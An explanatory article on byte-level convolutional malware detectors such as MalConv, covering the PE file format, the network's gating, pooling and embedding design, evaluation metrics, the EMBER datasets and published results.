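# Byte-level convolutional malware detectors: how MalConv and its successors read files, and how input length, padding and embedding affect robustness

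## What does a detector see when it reads a program as raw bytes?

Byte-level malware detectors are neural networks that classify a program as malicious or benign from the sequence of bytes in its file. Antivirus products have traditionally relied on signatures, which are hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malware. A signature usually misses a new program, even one that does the same thing as an old one. Machine learning instead trains a model on many files labelled malicious or benign, in the hope that what it learns carries over to unlabelled files. The best-known byte-level detector is MalConv, described in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) by Raff, Barker and colleagues.

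### Judging a file without running it

MalConv and its successors rely on static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program, usually inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and records what it does, such as which system functions it calls and which network addresses it contacts. Raff and colleagues expect dynamic analysis to be part of any long-term solution, but they set it aside for practical reasons. Virtual machines need a lot of computing power, and some malware can detect them and change its behaviour. The simulated machine may also differ from the computers that the malware targets, which would make the recorded behaviour a poor guide to what the malware does on those computers.

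Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, note that static detection is undecidable in general, so no procedure can give the right answer for every possible program. Still, a static detector can stop a malicious file before it runs. A common obstacle is packing, which compresses or encrypts most of a program and restores it only when the program starts, leaving the detector with mostly scrambled data. Many benign programs are packed too, so packing alone is weak evidence of malware.

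*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 30 Windows malware detectors, distinguishes feature-based static detectors from end-to-end ones. In a feature-based model, experts decide beforehand which properties of a file matter, and a program extracts them. Anderson and Roth's feature set is the standard example. Five of its eight groups require software that understands the file format: general facts (such as file size), header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and the name, size and entropy of each section. Entropy measures how unpredictable the bytes are; compressed and encrypted data score high. The other three groups, which don't require such software, are a count of each byte value, a table relating byte values to local entropy, and statistics about readable text. Each file, whatever its length, becomes a list of 2,351 numbers.

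An end-to-end detector learns directly from the bytes, without a file parser or expert-designed features. Raff and colleagues argue that malware often breaks the rules of the file format, which makes parsers hard to build, and that experts have to keep revising their features as malware authors adapt. In contrast, Anderson and Roth argue that the format is highly structured and that features taken from this structure may stay useful indefinitely.

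### What is in the file

Windows programs and shared libraries use the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Microsoft (2017) specifies. A PE file opens with a DOS header, a relic of Microsoft's older operating system. The header begins with the letters MZ and comes with a stub, a tiny program that only prints "This program cannot be run in DOS mode". Sixty bytes into the file is the part that Windows needs, a pointer to the PE header.

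The PE header begins with the letters PE and two zero bytes. It then gives the type of processor, the number of sections and a timestamp, followed by a longer block with the address where execution starts and a directory of important tables, such as the list of imported functions. The section table comes next and uses 40 bytes per section to record its name, its position and size both in the file and in memory, and whether it contains code or data. The sections themselves follow the table. Code usually sits in a section named .text, global variables in .data, and icons and other resources in .rsrc, but according to MSDN Magazine, the operating system ignores these names, which are there for people to read.

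Some files have extra bytes after the last section. Ponte and colleagues call these bytes the overlay, and the Windows loader, which brings programs into memory, ignores them. Digital certificates, which are used to verify a program's publisher, also belong at the end of the file, and the loader does not map them into memory.

Even inside the sections, some bytes do nothing. Each section's starting position and size on disk must be multiples of the file's alignment, which Microsoft allows to be any power of two from 512 to 65,536 bytes, with 512 as the default. Real content seldom fills the space exactly. MSDN Magazine prints the section table of the Windows XP version of KERNEL32.DLL, a core Windows library. The code section needs 476,760 bytes but takes up 477,184 on disk, or 932 blocks of 512, so the last 424 bytes are filler. A detector that reads raw bytes receives the filler and the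 overlay along with everything else, and nothing in the byte sequence marks them as inactive. Changing them can therefore affect the detector's output without affecting the program.

The order of a file's contents can also vary. Raff and colleagues write that a PE file's contents can be arranged in almost any order, with only the DOS header fixed, because everything else is found through pointers. Microsoft's rules are a little stricter, requiring the sections' data to follow the order of their addresses in memory. But the linker, which assembles the finished program, chooses those addresses, so the same program can still be arranged in many ways. Functions within the code section can also move, provided that every reference to them is updated. A detector that checked for a telltale pattern only at a fixed position, such as byte 40,000, would therefore miss it in most files.

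A byte's position also determines what it means. At the start of a PE file, the value 77 is the M in MZ, and in a list of imported functions it might be the M in MessageBox. In 32-bit code for Intel processors, it is an instruction that subtracts one from a register, a small storage slot in the processor. In 64-bit code, it is a prefix that modifies the next instruction. In a greyscale icon, it is a fairly dark grey. As the lowest byte of a stored integer it adds 77 to the total, and one place higher it adds 19,712 (77 × 256). The values 77 and 78 are therefore nearly the same shade in an image, but their numerical closeness means little in code.

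### The network's vocabulary

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient is the list of slopes that give, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − (step size) × (slope of the loss for that weight)

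and repeats this over many files. The same calculus also works on a network's input, where the slopes show which parts of a file the verdict depends on most.

A filter is a short row of weights. Convolution slides the filter along the input, and at each stop multiplies the numbers underneath by the weights and adds up the products. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 0, 2 and the filter is 1, −1, 2. The first stop gives 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 and the second gives 1 − 0 + 4 = 5. Because the weights stay the same at every stop, a filter that responds to a pattern will respond to it anywhere in the input, which suits files whose contents can appear at different positions.

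The stride, which was 1 in the example, is how far the filter moves between stops. A filter of width w and stride s makes (n − w)/s + 1 stops, rounded down, on an input of n numbers, so a larger stride means fewer results to store. When the stride equals the width, the filter covers the input in separate blocks, and a pattern that straddles two blocks never appears whole in either.

Pooling condenses several results into one. Max pooling keeps the largest, which is 5 in the example, and average pooling takes the mean, 3.5. Global pooling covers the whole length of the file, so it produces one number per filter however long the file is.

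### Keeping score

A detector usually outputs a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Even a 1% false positive rate produces 1,000 false alarms when a detector scans 100,000 benign files, which is why papers often give the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%.

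Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious files correctly flagged and the share of benign files correctly passed. Raff and colleagues use it because their test sets have different mixes of malicious and benign files. One set holds 43,967 malicious and 21,854 benign files, so a model that flagged everything would have an ordinary accuracy of 66.8% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Raff and colleagues value it because analysts work through suspicious files in order of priority, and a single file can take an analyst more than ten hours. But much of the area comes from false positive rates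 that no product could tolerate, so two models with nearly the same AUC can differ at the low rates a product needs.

F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged files that really are malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 depends on the mix of files in the test set, since precision falls when malware is rare. Ponte and colleagues set the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate before computing F1 for six of their 30 models. The other 24 have guarantees against small changes to a file and decide by majority vote, so their false positive rates are not fixed.

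Papers use two further measures to describe how a detector performs on files altered to evade it. The evasion rate is the share of previously detected malicious files that the model calls benign after the change. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and 270 of those 900 pass as benign once altered, the evasion rate is 30% (270 of 900). The detection rate on the altered files is 63% (630 of 1,000), assuming that the 100 files it missed at first still get through.

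Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, measures the size of a change as the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into another. For example, the three-byte files 77 90 144 and 90 144 0 differ at every position, but their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the 77 from the front of the first file and adding a 0 at the end produces the second. Ponte and colleagues measure an attack's budget this way because some attacks insert bytes and others overwrite them.

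### The files behind the numbers

Results depend heavily on which files a model was trained and tested on. Raff and colleagues use two collections. In Group A, the benign files come from a clean installation of Windows with some common applications, and the malware comes from VirusShare, a public archive. Group B comes from an antivirus company and is meant to resemble the files found on real machines. Models trained on data like Group A learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign" and failed on Group B, while models trained on Group B also worked on Group A. The team therefore trained only on Group B and used Group A as the harder test of whether a model generalises. Outsiders cannot repeat the training because Group B is private.

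Copyright law often prevents researchers from sharing benign programs, so Anderson and Roth released the EMBER collections with features, labels and a hash (a short fingerprint that identifies a file) for each program, but not the programs themselves. This suits feature-based models, but developers of end-to-end models have to find the original files elsewhere. Ponte and colleagues recovered 99% of the 2017 edition's malicious files but only 87% of its benign ones through VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products.

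| Collection | Malicious | Benign | Unlabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, test | 43,967 | 21,854 | – |
| Group B, training | 200,000 | 200,000 | – |
| Group B, larger training set | 1,011,766 | 1,000,020 | – |
| Group B, test | 40,000 | 37,349 | – |
| EMBER 2017 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| EMBER 2018 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| EMBER2024, without challenge set | 1,616,000 | 1,616,000 | – |

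In the 2017 edition of the EMBER dataset, a file counts as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors flagged it, and as benign only if none did. Anderson and Roth acknowledge that excluding the doubtful cases makes the dataset relatively easy. The test files all come from the last two months of 2017, so models are tested on newer software than they were trained on. The 2018 edition holds a million files, according to *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026). *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021) puts 600,000 of the labelled files in the training set, which leaves 200,000 for testing.

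*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updates the series with files from September 2023 to December 2024. It covers six file types, including Android apps and PDF documents, and the last 12 of its 64 weeks form the test set. Its most useful addition may be a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first but that several flagged a month or more later.

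Anderson and Roth also supplied what has become the usual baseline, gradient-boosted decision trees trained on the EMBER features. A decision tree classifies a file through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Their model had 100 small trees and fewer than 10,000 parameters, and it trained in three hours. The MalConv they trained for comparison had about a million parameters and took ten days on two graphics processors. The trees did slightly better on the EMBER test files, even without tuning, with an AUC of 0.99911 against MalConv's 0.99821. They detected 98.2% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate, against 97.3% for MalConv, and 92.99% at a 0.1% rate, against 92.2%.

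The baseline, trees trained on EMBER features, has held up since. It comes first of the 30 models in Ponte and colleagues' ranking, which averages accuracy, stability over time, resistance to attack and speed. On accuracy alone MalConv matches it, with an F1 of 0.99 for each. But the baseline does worse on the challenge set. Joyce and colleagues trained new trees on the EMBER2024 training set, which covers the first 52 weeks, and tested them on the challenge files mixed with the benign test files. The AUC fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542. The area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which is more sensitive to false alarms when malware is rare, fell much further, from 0.9971 to 0.5722.

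## How does MalConv turn two million bytes into one verdict?

MalConv has a single convolutional layer, whereas image-recognition networks often have dozens. It outputs the estimated probability that a file is malicious, and by default a file scoring 0.5 or more counts as malware. Raff and colleagues settled on this design in 2017 after many larger ones had failed. Their original filter window was 500 bytes long, and most later versions use 512.

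### Cutting the file into windows

MalConv reads at most the first two million bytes of a file, and padding brings shorter files up to the required length. The padding is a 257th symbol, added to the 256 possible byte values. An embedding table replaces each symbol with eight numbers learned in training, because a byte's numerical value is a poor guide to its meaning. A full-length file becomes a table of 2,000,000 rows and eight columns.

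Two convolutions then work side by side on this table. Each has 128 filters, and each filter covers 500 bytes, or 4,000 numbers, at a time. The stride is also 500, so the windows lie end to end without overlapping:

(2,000,000 − 500) / 500 + 1 = 4,000 windows

At window t, filter j of the first convolution computes

a(t, j) = b(j) + Σ W(j, k, d) × z(t, k, d)

Here z(t, k, d) is the d-th of the eight numbers that represent the k-th byte of the window, W holds the filter's weights, and b(j) is a constant called the bias. The sum runs over all 500 bytes and all eight numbers for each byte.

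Using a stride as long as the window weakens the convolution's position independence. If a pattern moves by exactly 500 bytes, the filter gives the same response one window later, but if it moves by 24 bytes, different weights multiply its bytes and the response changes. This may be why 512-byte windows have replaced 500-byte ones. By default, the contents of a PE file's sections start at multiples of 512 bytes, so they line up with the start of a 512-byte window. With 500-byte windows, a section that starts at byte 1,024 begins 24 bytes into a window, and one that starts at byte 4,096 begins 96 bytes in. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2021) note in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, a follow-up to the MalConv paper, that several studies got better results with a power of two, which they attribute to alignment.

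### The gate

The second convolution has the same shape as the first but its own weights, V and c. Its output passes through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result acts as a gate on the first convolution:

g(t, j) = σ(c(j) + Σ V(j, k, d) × z(t, k, d))

h(t, j) = a(t, j) × g(t, j)

Each filter in the first convolution is paired with a filter in the second that reads the same 500 bytes and controls how much of the first filter's response gets through. Suppose the first filter gives 1.2 for some window. If the paired filter gives 1.1, the gate is σ(1.1) = 0.75 and a response of 0.9 gets through. If it gives −3, the gate is 0.05 and the response falls to 0.06.

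Raff and colleagues took MalConv's gate from Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), who used it in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* to predict the next word of a text. Older gates also passed the first convolution's output through the tanh function, whose slope is at most 1 and usually less, so the gradient shrank at every layer on its way back through the network. Without tanh, one part of the gradient is scaled only by the gate, and Dauphin and colleagues found that such networks trained faster and predicted words better. Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, also explain MalConv's gate as a remedy for vanishing gradients.

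That explanation is less convincing for MalConv, which has only one convolutional layer for the gradient to cross. The gate's other benefit, selecting which responses matter, seems more relevant. Raff and colleagues describe the performance of ungated convolutions as similar but inferior, so the gain from gating was modest.

### Keeping one window per filter

After gating, the network holds 4,000 × 128 = 512,000 numbers for the file. Global max pooling keeps only each filter's largest:

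m(j) = the largest h(t, j) over all windows t

Pooling leaves 128 numbers, one per filter. Each comes from a single window, so at most 128 of the 4,000 windows reach the decision, which is 64,000 bytes or 3.2% of the file. The number is lower when several filters peak in the same window. The other windows affect the verdict only in that their responses are lower than the ones kept. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues point out that during training, the gradient is exactly zero for every response that pooling discards.

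A dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, then combines the 128 peaks into 128 new numbers. It replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. A final weighted sum and a sigmoid produce the probability:

r(i) = max(0, u(i) + Σ U(i, j) × m(j))

p = σ(v₀ + Σ v(i) × r(i))

Some descriptions of MalConv give the last layer two outputs, one for benign and one for malicious, and apply softmax to turn them into probabilities that add up to 1. This is mathematically equivalent to a single sigmoid output, because the softmax probability for malicious equals the sigmoid of the malicious score minus the benign score.

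The dense layer lets the network respond to combinations of filter peaks. Suppose that one filter detects encryption routines, another detects code that opens files, and a dense unit computes max(0, m(1) + m(2) − 1), where m(1) and m(2) are the two filters' peaks. Peaks of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7, while 0.9 and 0 give 0. MalConv can learn such a rule even when the two pieces of evidence lie far apart in the file, because the peaks meet in the dense layer wherever they came from. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues use almost the same example to argue that it cannot. But MalConv cannot change which window supplies a filter's peak based on what another part of the file contains. It also loses the order of the windows and the number of times a pattern occurs.

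A toy file with four windows and two filters shows the last steps. To keep the example short, the toy network has no dense layer, so its two peak responses go straight to the output. The table lists the responses after gating.

| Filter | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Peak | Output weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware filter | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +2 |
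| Benign filter | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −2 |

With a bias of −0.5, the score is 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the probability is σ(0.7) = 0.67, so the file counts as malware. If the malware filter's response in window 4 rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the verdict would stay the same, because the filter's highest response would still be in window 2.

Average pooling would change the verdict to benign. The malware filter's mean is 0.3 and the benign filter's is 0.15, so the score becomes 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the probability 0.45. A network trained with average pooling would learn different weights, but in a real file averaging would still shrink a strong response in one window to 1/4,000 of its size.

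### Counting the parameters

For the version with 512-byte windows and a single output, the parameters (weights and biases) add up as follows.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 257 × 8 | 2,056 |
| First convolution | 512 × 8 × 128 + 128 | 524,416 |
| Second convolution (gate) | 512 × 8 × 128 + 128 | 524,416 |
| Dense layer | 128 × 128 + 128 | 16,512 |
| Output | 128 + 1 | 129 |
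| Total | | 1,067,529 |

The total number of parameters exactly matches the figure Ponte and colleagues give in EXE-Bench. The two convolutions account for 98% of them. The same filters process every window, so a longer file needs more computation but no more parameters.

In 2017 Raff and colleagues reported that MalConv has 134,632 parameters. That cannot be right for the network they describe, because a single convolution with 128 filters, each covering 500 bytes of eight numbers, already has 512,000 weights. With 500-byte windows, the whole network has 1,042,953 parameters. The 2021 follow-up gives about one million, as do Anderson and Roth, who trained MalConv with settings that its designers had checked.

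### Why one wide layer

Memory limits shaped much of the design. To compute gradients, a network must keep its intermediate results during each training step. With a stride of 1, a single convolution with 128 filters would produce about 256 million numbers per file, or roughly a gigabyte at four bytes each. A stride of 500 cuts this to 512,000 numbers, or two megabytes. Even so, training on 256 files at a time filled the 128 gigabytes of graphics memory in a DGX-1, an Nvidia machine with eight graphics processors.

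Such a long stride needs an equally wide filter, or the network would skip bytes. Raff and colleagues describe the wide filter as a way to pack much of the information into one convolution. The usual alternative is a stack of narrow filters, where each layer covers a longer stretch of the input than the one below. Image networks typically double the number of filters after each round of pooling to keep the amount of information per layer roughly constant. This was impractical with two million positions, so the deeper networks had to shrink their data very quickly from layer to layer, which the team found hindered learning.

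Limited training feedback was another constraint. MalConv gets one label, malicious or benign, for two million bytes, while a translation network learns from an error at every word it predicts and a network that generates audio learns from an error at every time step.

Max pooling suits malware detection because many informative patterns occur only once in a file. Much of a malicious file can be ordinary code that benign programs also contain, especially when someone has inserted malware into a legitimate program. Average pooling works best when informative patterns occur throughout the file. Raff and colleagues found that average pooling also converged but did worse on validation files, which they held out during training to compare designs.

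In 2018, however, Krčál and colleagues at the antivirus company Avast reported that replacing average with max pooling in their own, deeper network cut its score, the area under the curve at false positive rates below 0.1%, by about 20%. The same change improved accuracy or the training loss, so the choice may depend partly on the goal. Krčál's group also used only files of up to 512 kilobytes. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues later trained the Avast network with max pooling on files of all sizes and got an accuracy of 85.8%, against 91.1% for MalConv. They took this to suggest that average pooling matters less for longer files. But the comparison doesn't settle the question, because they never trained the average-pooling version on those files. They had estimated that training even a version limited to two megabytes would take five months.

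### What failed

Raff and colleagues tried up to 13 convolutional layers, with filters only 3 to 10 bytes wide and shortcuts between layers like those that help very deep image networks, but performance got worse. These networks used so much memory that each graphics processor could handle only four to eight files at a time, and some ran for weeks or months without clearly converging. To save memory, the team also fixed some layers at their random starting weights. Many of those networks fitted the training files well but scored 60% or less on test files, a sign of overfitting (memorising the training data instead of learning patterns that carry over).

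Widening the network with more filters or larger embeddings also increased overfitting. Dauphin and colleagues had found the opposite in language modeling, where larger models generally performed better.

Recurrent layers, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward, reduced test accuracy. The team cut the convolution's output into equal pieces and gave the recurrent layer one piece per step. Each piece arrived as a flat list of numbers, so the layer could recognise a pattern only if it appeared at the same position within its piece, and the contents of programs don't line up that way. Cutting the file before the convolution was no better, partly because it disturbed the convolution's responses near every cut.

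Training on random pieces of 500, 1,000 or 10,000 bytes needed far less memory. These models reached accuracies of up to 95% but often only 65–80% on new files, and on average only one in ten training runs produced a usable model. The labels caused these failures, because every piece of a malicious file was labelled "malicious", including standard code that benign programs share. The network could therefore fit the labels only by memorising the pieces. Averaging the verdicts on several random pieces of a file didn't help.

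Batch normalisation is a standard technique that usually speeds up training by rescaling a layer's outputs to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across each batch of training files. In MalConv it stopped learning almost entirely. Accuracy reached at most 60% on the training files and 50% on the test files, which is no better than guessing. Raff and colleagues suspected a software fault and rebuilt the network in four frameworks, but got the same result.

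They then plotted the convolutional layer's responses, which formed a smooth, single-peaked curve in image networks but a jagged curve with several peaks in MalConv. They hypothesise that code, text and icons each produce their own cluster of responses, which breaks batch normalisation's assumption that responses roughly follow a bell curve. As support, they cite the models trained on small pieces of files, where most bytes are of one kind. With batch normalisation, those models exceeded 60% accuracy on the training files but stayed at 50% on the test files. The hypothesis may therefore explain why the network could not fit its training data, but not why it failed to generalise.

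The team also rejected on principle the popular idea of treating a file as a greyscale picture. In a picture 256 bytes wide, a three-by-three-pixel filter would read bytes 0–2, 256–258 and 512–514 together, although nothing in a program relates bytes at that spacing. The picture's width is also arbitrary.

Later experiments support the choice of a shallow network, at least for long inputs. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues tested up to six layers, and more layers never beat one. They also ran an automated search of 100 trials that varied the number of layers, the number of filters, the stride and the embedding size. The search occupied all their graphics processors for several months, and MalConv's original settings were as good as any it found. The network already classified at least 99.9% of its training files correctly, so it had almost no errors left to learn from. They also considered attention,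 a mechanism that lets each part of the input draw on every other part, but estimated that every attention method they tried would need at least a century for a single epoch, which is one pass through the training files.

Deeper networks have worked better on short inputs. Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, analysed a network with five convolutional layers that reads about 100 kilobytes. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, trained a 12-layer transformer, a network built around attention, on the first 50,000 bytes of each file. It reached 98.35% accuracy on 30,233 test files, against 97.98% for the Avast network and 95.71% for MalConv. In a separate test of input lengths, the transformer reached 98.13% at 50,000 bytes and 98.35% at 150,000, so the 98.35% in the main comparison may come from a longer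 input or another training run. Either way, its lead over MalConv is more than two percentage points.

This result doesn't contradict the one from 2017. The transformer read 50,000 bytes, a fortieth of MalConv's usual input and short enough for a deep network to fit in memory, and it was pretrained on the bytes of image files. At that length, each of MalConv's 128 filters takes its maximum over only about 100 windows, so most of the reasons for its design no longer apply.

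### The results in 2017

Raff and colleagues trained on Group B and tested on Group B and the harder Group A. One rival model used the presence or absence of byte n-grams (short, exact byte sequences) as features. The other was a neural network that reads only about 300 bytes of the PE header. The table gives balanced accuracy and AUC.

| Model | Training files | Group A accuracy | Group A AUC | Group B accuracy | Group B AUC |
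| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalConv | 400,000 | 88.1% | 0.985 | 89.6% | 0.958 |
| MalConv without DeCov | 400,000 | 83.3% | 0.984 | 86.6% | 0.943 |
| Byte n-grams | 400,000 | 87.0% | 0.984 | 92.5% | 0.979 |
| PE-header network | 400,000 | 90.8% | 0.977 | 83.7% | 0.914 |
| MalConv | 2,011,786 | 94.0% | 0.981 | 90.9% | 0.982 |
| Byte n-grams | 2,011,786 | 82.6% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.970 |

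With 400,000 training files, MalConv was best or second best in every column, but the n-gram model beat it on Group B and the header network was more accurate on Group A. Raff and colleagues stressed that MalConv had the smallest difference between the two test groups, which they read as a sign of generalisation. That holds for accuracy, where the gap was 1.5 points for MalConv and 5.5 for n-grams, but for AUC MalConv had the larger gap, 0.027 against 0.005 for n-grams.

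DeCov is a penalty added during training that discourages units in the next-to-last layer from duplicating one another. On Group A it raised accuracy by 4.8 points but AUC by only 0.001. The network already ranked those files well without DeCov, but its scores were poorly placed relative to the threshold. Raff and colleagues concluded that DeCov mainly improves the placement of the threshold, although it also improved the ranking somewhat on Group B.

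The stronger evidence for MalConv came from training on the larger set of two million files. MalConv's balanced error on Group A fell from 11.9% to 6.0%, while the n-gram model got worse on both groups. On Group B, the n-gram model kept a small lead in accuracy, but MalConv overtook it in AUC. Raff and colleagues had predicted that n-grams would be brittle, since changing one byte breaks an exact match. They did not report detection rates at a fixed low false positive rate, so we can't tell from the table how well MalConv would have worked as a product.

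Training on 400,000 files took 16.75 hours per epoch on the DGX-1, or about a week for ten epochs. Training on the larger set took a month on the same machine. The network converged after about three epochs. Few groups had such hardware, and Raff, Fleshman and colleagues later wrote that the computational demands had made MalConv hard to replicate.

### Which windows won

Max pooling lets researchers trace a verdict back to particular bytes. Raff and colleagues located the window that produced each filter's peak and used the sign of its contribution to tell whether it counted towards "malicious" or "benign". They called the result a sparse class activation map because it marks at most 128 regions of a file. They made these maps for 224 randomly chosen files from Group A and sorted the marked regions by the part of the file they were in.

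| Part of the file | Towards malicious | Towards benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PE header | 15,871 | 11,183 |
| .text and CODE (program code) | 3,493 | 2,919 |
| UPX1 (packed content) | 697 | 596 |
| .data | 669 | 423 |
| .rdata (constants) | 383 | 243 |
| All regions, including parts not listed | 26,232 | 19,290 |

The PE header supplied 61% of the regions that counted towards a malicious verdict and 58% of those that counted towards a benign one. Raff and colleagues presented this lower share as progress, because earlier n-gram models on the same data had drawn almost all their information from the header. About 13–15% of the regions came from program code. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues report that the header is usually under 400 bytes, which fits in one or two of the 4,000 windows, so a large share of the filters must have peaked at nearly the same place.

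The counts need some caution because they add up to about 203 regions per file, more than the 128 that the method allows, so some regions must appear more than once, perhaps in both columns. They also give every region equal weight, although the network does not, so a header region might decide a verdict or barely affect it. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) were more critical in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, concluding from their own analysis that MalConv concentrates on the wrong bytes.

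Regions in UPX1, a section that the common packer UPX creates, counted towards benign almost as often as towards malicious. Raff and colleagues suggested that the network may therefore have avoided treating every packed file as malware. Other byte-level networks have not always avoided this. Eljamal and Hendawi's transformer wrongly flagged 14.24% of the benign files in the highest entropy range, compared with 1.94% of benign files overall.

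## Why is each byte replaced by a vector instead of being read as a number?

A byte is already a number from 0 to 255, so a filter could read it directly. This would be simpler and would shrink MalConv's two convolutions to an eighth of their size, because each filter would need one weight per byte instead of eight. The argument for using an embedding table depends on what a filter does with the numbers it reads.

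### What a filter does with raw values

Suppose a filter reads bytes divided by 255 and multiplies the value at each position by that position's weight, w. Changing a byte from 127 to 128 then changes the filter's response by only w/255, so whatever the filter has learned about 127 applies almost unchanged to 128.

The byte values 127 and 128 are adjacent numbers, but they have little in common in machine code. At the start of an Intel instruction, 127 is a jump that happens if one number is greater than another, while 128 begins an arithmetic or comparison operation on a single byte. Many instructions also contain a signed one-byte number, where 127 means 127 but 128 means −128. If that number is the distance of a short jump, 127 sends the processor forward and 128 sends it back.

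A single weight also produces a straight line. The response to 232, which begins a function call, always lies exactly halfway between the responses to 231 and 233. A positive weight makes the response highest for 255 and a negative weight makes it highest for 0, so no weight can make the filter respond most strongly to function calls. With a table, the filter has eight weights at each position, and its response to byte b there is

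c(b) = Σ W(d) × E(b, d)

where E(b, d) is the d-th number in the table's row for b. Since every byte has its own row, 232 can score high while 231 and 233 score low.

Raff and colleagues rejected raw byte values because they imply that some bytes are inherently closer than others, which is false when a byte's meaning depends on its context. The embedding table removes this false order but doesn't account for context either, because it gives 232 the same eight numbers whether that byte starts a function call or colours a pixel in an icon. The filter still has to infer the context from the other bytes in its window.

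### Three ways to measure the distance between bytes

The simplest alternative to raw values is one-hot coding, which represents each byte as a list of 256 numbers, with a 1 at the position for that byte's value and 0 everywhere else. The codes for any two different byte values differ by 1 in two positions, so the distance between them is always √(1² + 1²) = √2.

Krčál, Švec and colleagues, in *Deep Convolutional Malware Classifiers Can Learn from Raw Executables and Labels Only* (2018), used a shorter code for their network at Avast. It has eight numbers, one for each bit of the byte, and each number is 1/16 or −1/16 depending on the bit. Where two bytes differ in a bit, their codes differ by 1/8. If they differ in h bits, the distance is

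√(h × (1/8)²) = √h / 8

In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000. They differ in all eight bits, so this code puts them as far apart as any two bytes can be. The table compares the three measures on four pairs. The scales differ, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Pair | One possible meaning | Numeric distance | One-hot distance | Differing bits | Bit-code distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
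| 127, 128 | Conditional jump; arithmetic | 1 | 1.41 | 8 | 0.354 |
| 116, 117 | Jump if equal; jump if not equal | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 65, 97 | A; a | 32 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0, 255 | Filler; filler | 255 | 1.41 | 8 | 0.354 |

Coding each byte as its eight bits captures some real structure. The capital and small forms of a letter differ in one bit by design, as do opposite conditional jumps. But this code puts 0 and 255 at the maximum distance, even though both can serve as filler between sections. One-hot coding avoids this problem because it puts every pair of different bytes at the same distance.

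Giving each byte value and the padding symbol its own dimension keeps them all equally far apart, but each byte then needs 257 numbers. One of MalConv's convolutions with 512-byte windows would need 16.8 million weights, compared with 524,288 when each byte gets eight numbers. A space with eight dimensions has room for at most nine points that are all equally far from one another, so a table that gives 257 symbols eight numbers each must place some of them closer together than others.

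*Detecting malicious PDF using CNN* (2020) describes its embedding table as a one-hot vector multiplied by a matrix, which turns each byte into 16 numbers and is trained with the rest of the network. A filter that reads embedded bytes is therefore a restricted filter on one-hot codes. At every position, its responses to the 257 symbols must be a weighted mix of the same few columns of the table (eight in MalConv).

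### How training shapes the table

A learned embedding table starts with random numbers, which training adjusts like any other weights. In MalConv, a byte's row changes only through the byte's occurrences in windows that produced a filter's maximum output. The row of a byte that seldom appears in such windows stays near its random starting values. Bytes that affect the loss in similar ways receive similar updates, so their rows tend to end up close together. If confusing two bytes reduces accuracy, training pushes their rows apart.

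Coull and Gardner examined the embedding in their five-layer network, which represents each of the 257 symbols as ten numbers. They reasoned that bytes the network can use interchangeably should form dense clusters, while a byte that is hard to replace with another should stand alone. They trained three versions of the network and ran a clustering algorithm on each one's embedding table.

| Training | Files | Malicious share | Bytes standing alone | F1 |
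| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 7.27 million | 50% | 13 | 0.943 |
| Baseline | 15.62 million | 20% | 31 | 0.919 |
| Baseline with dropout | 15.62 million | 20% | 158 | 0.869 |

Dropout switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. In the first two versions, a single cluster held the vast majority of the bytes. Both tables separate 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the rest, along with the letters e, o and t and the function-call byte 232. The baseline version also separated the letters W and s, the newline character and two loop instructions. The values 0 to 3 can stand for four of the processor's registers, which is a plausible explanation for their separation, but they are also common small integers.

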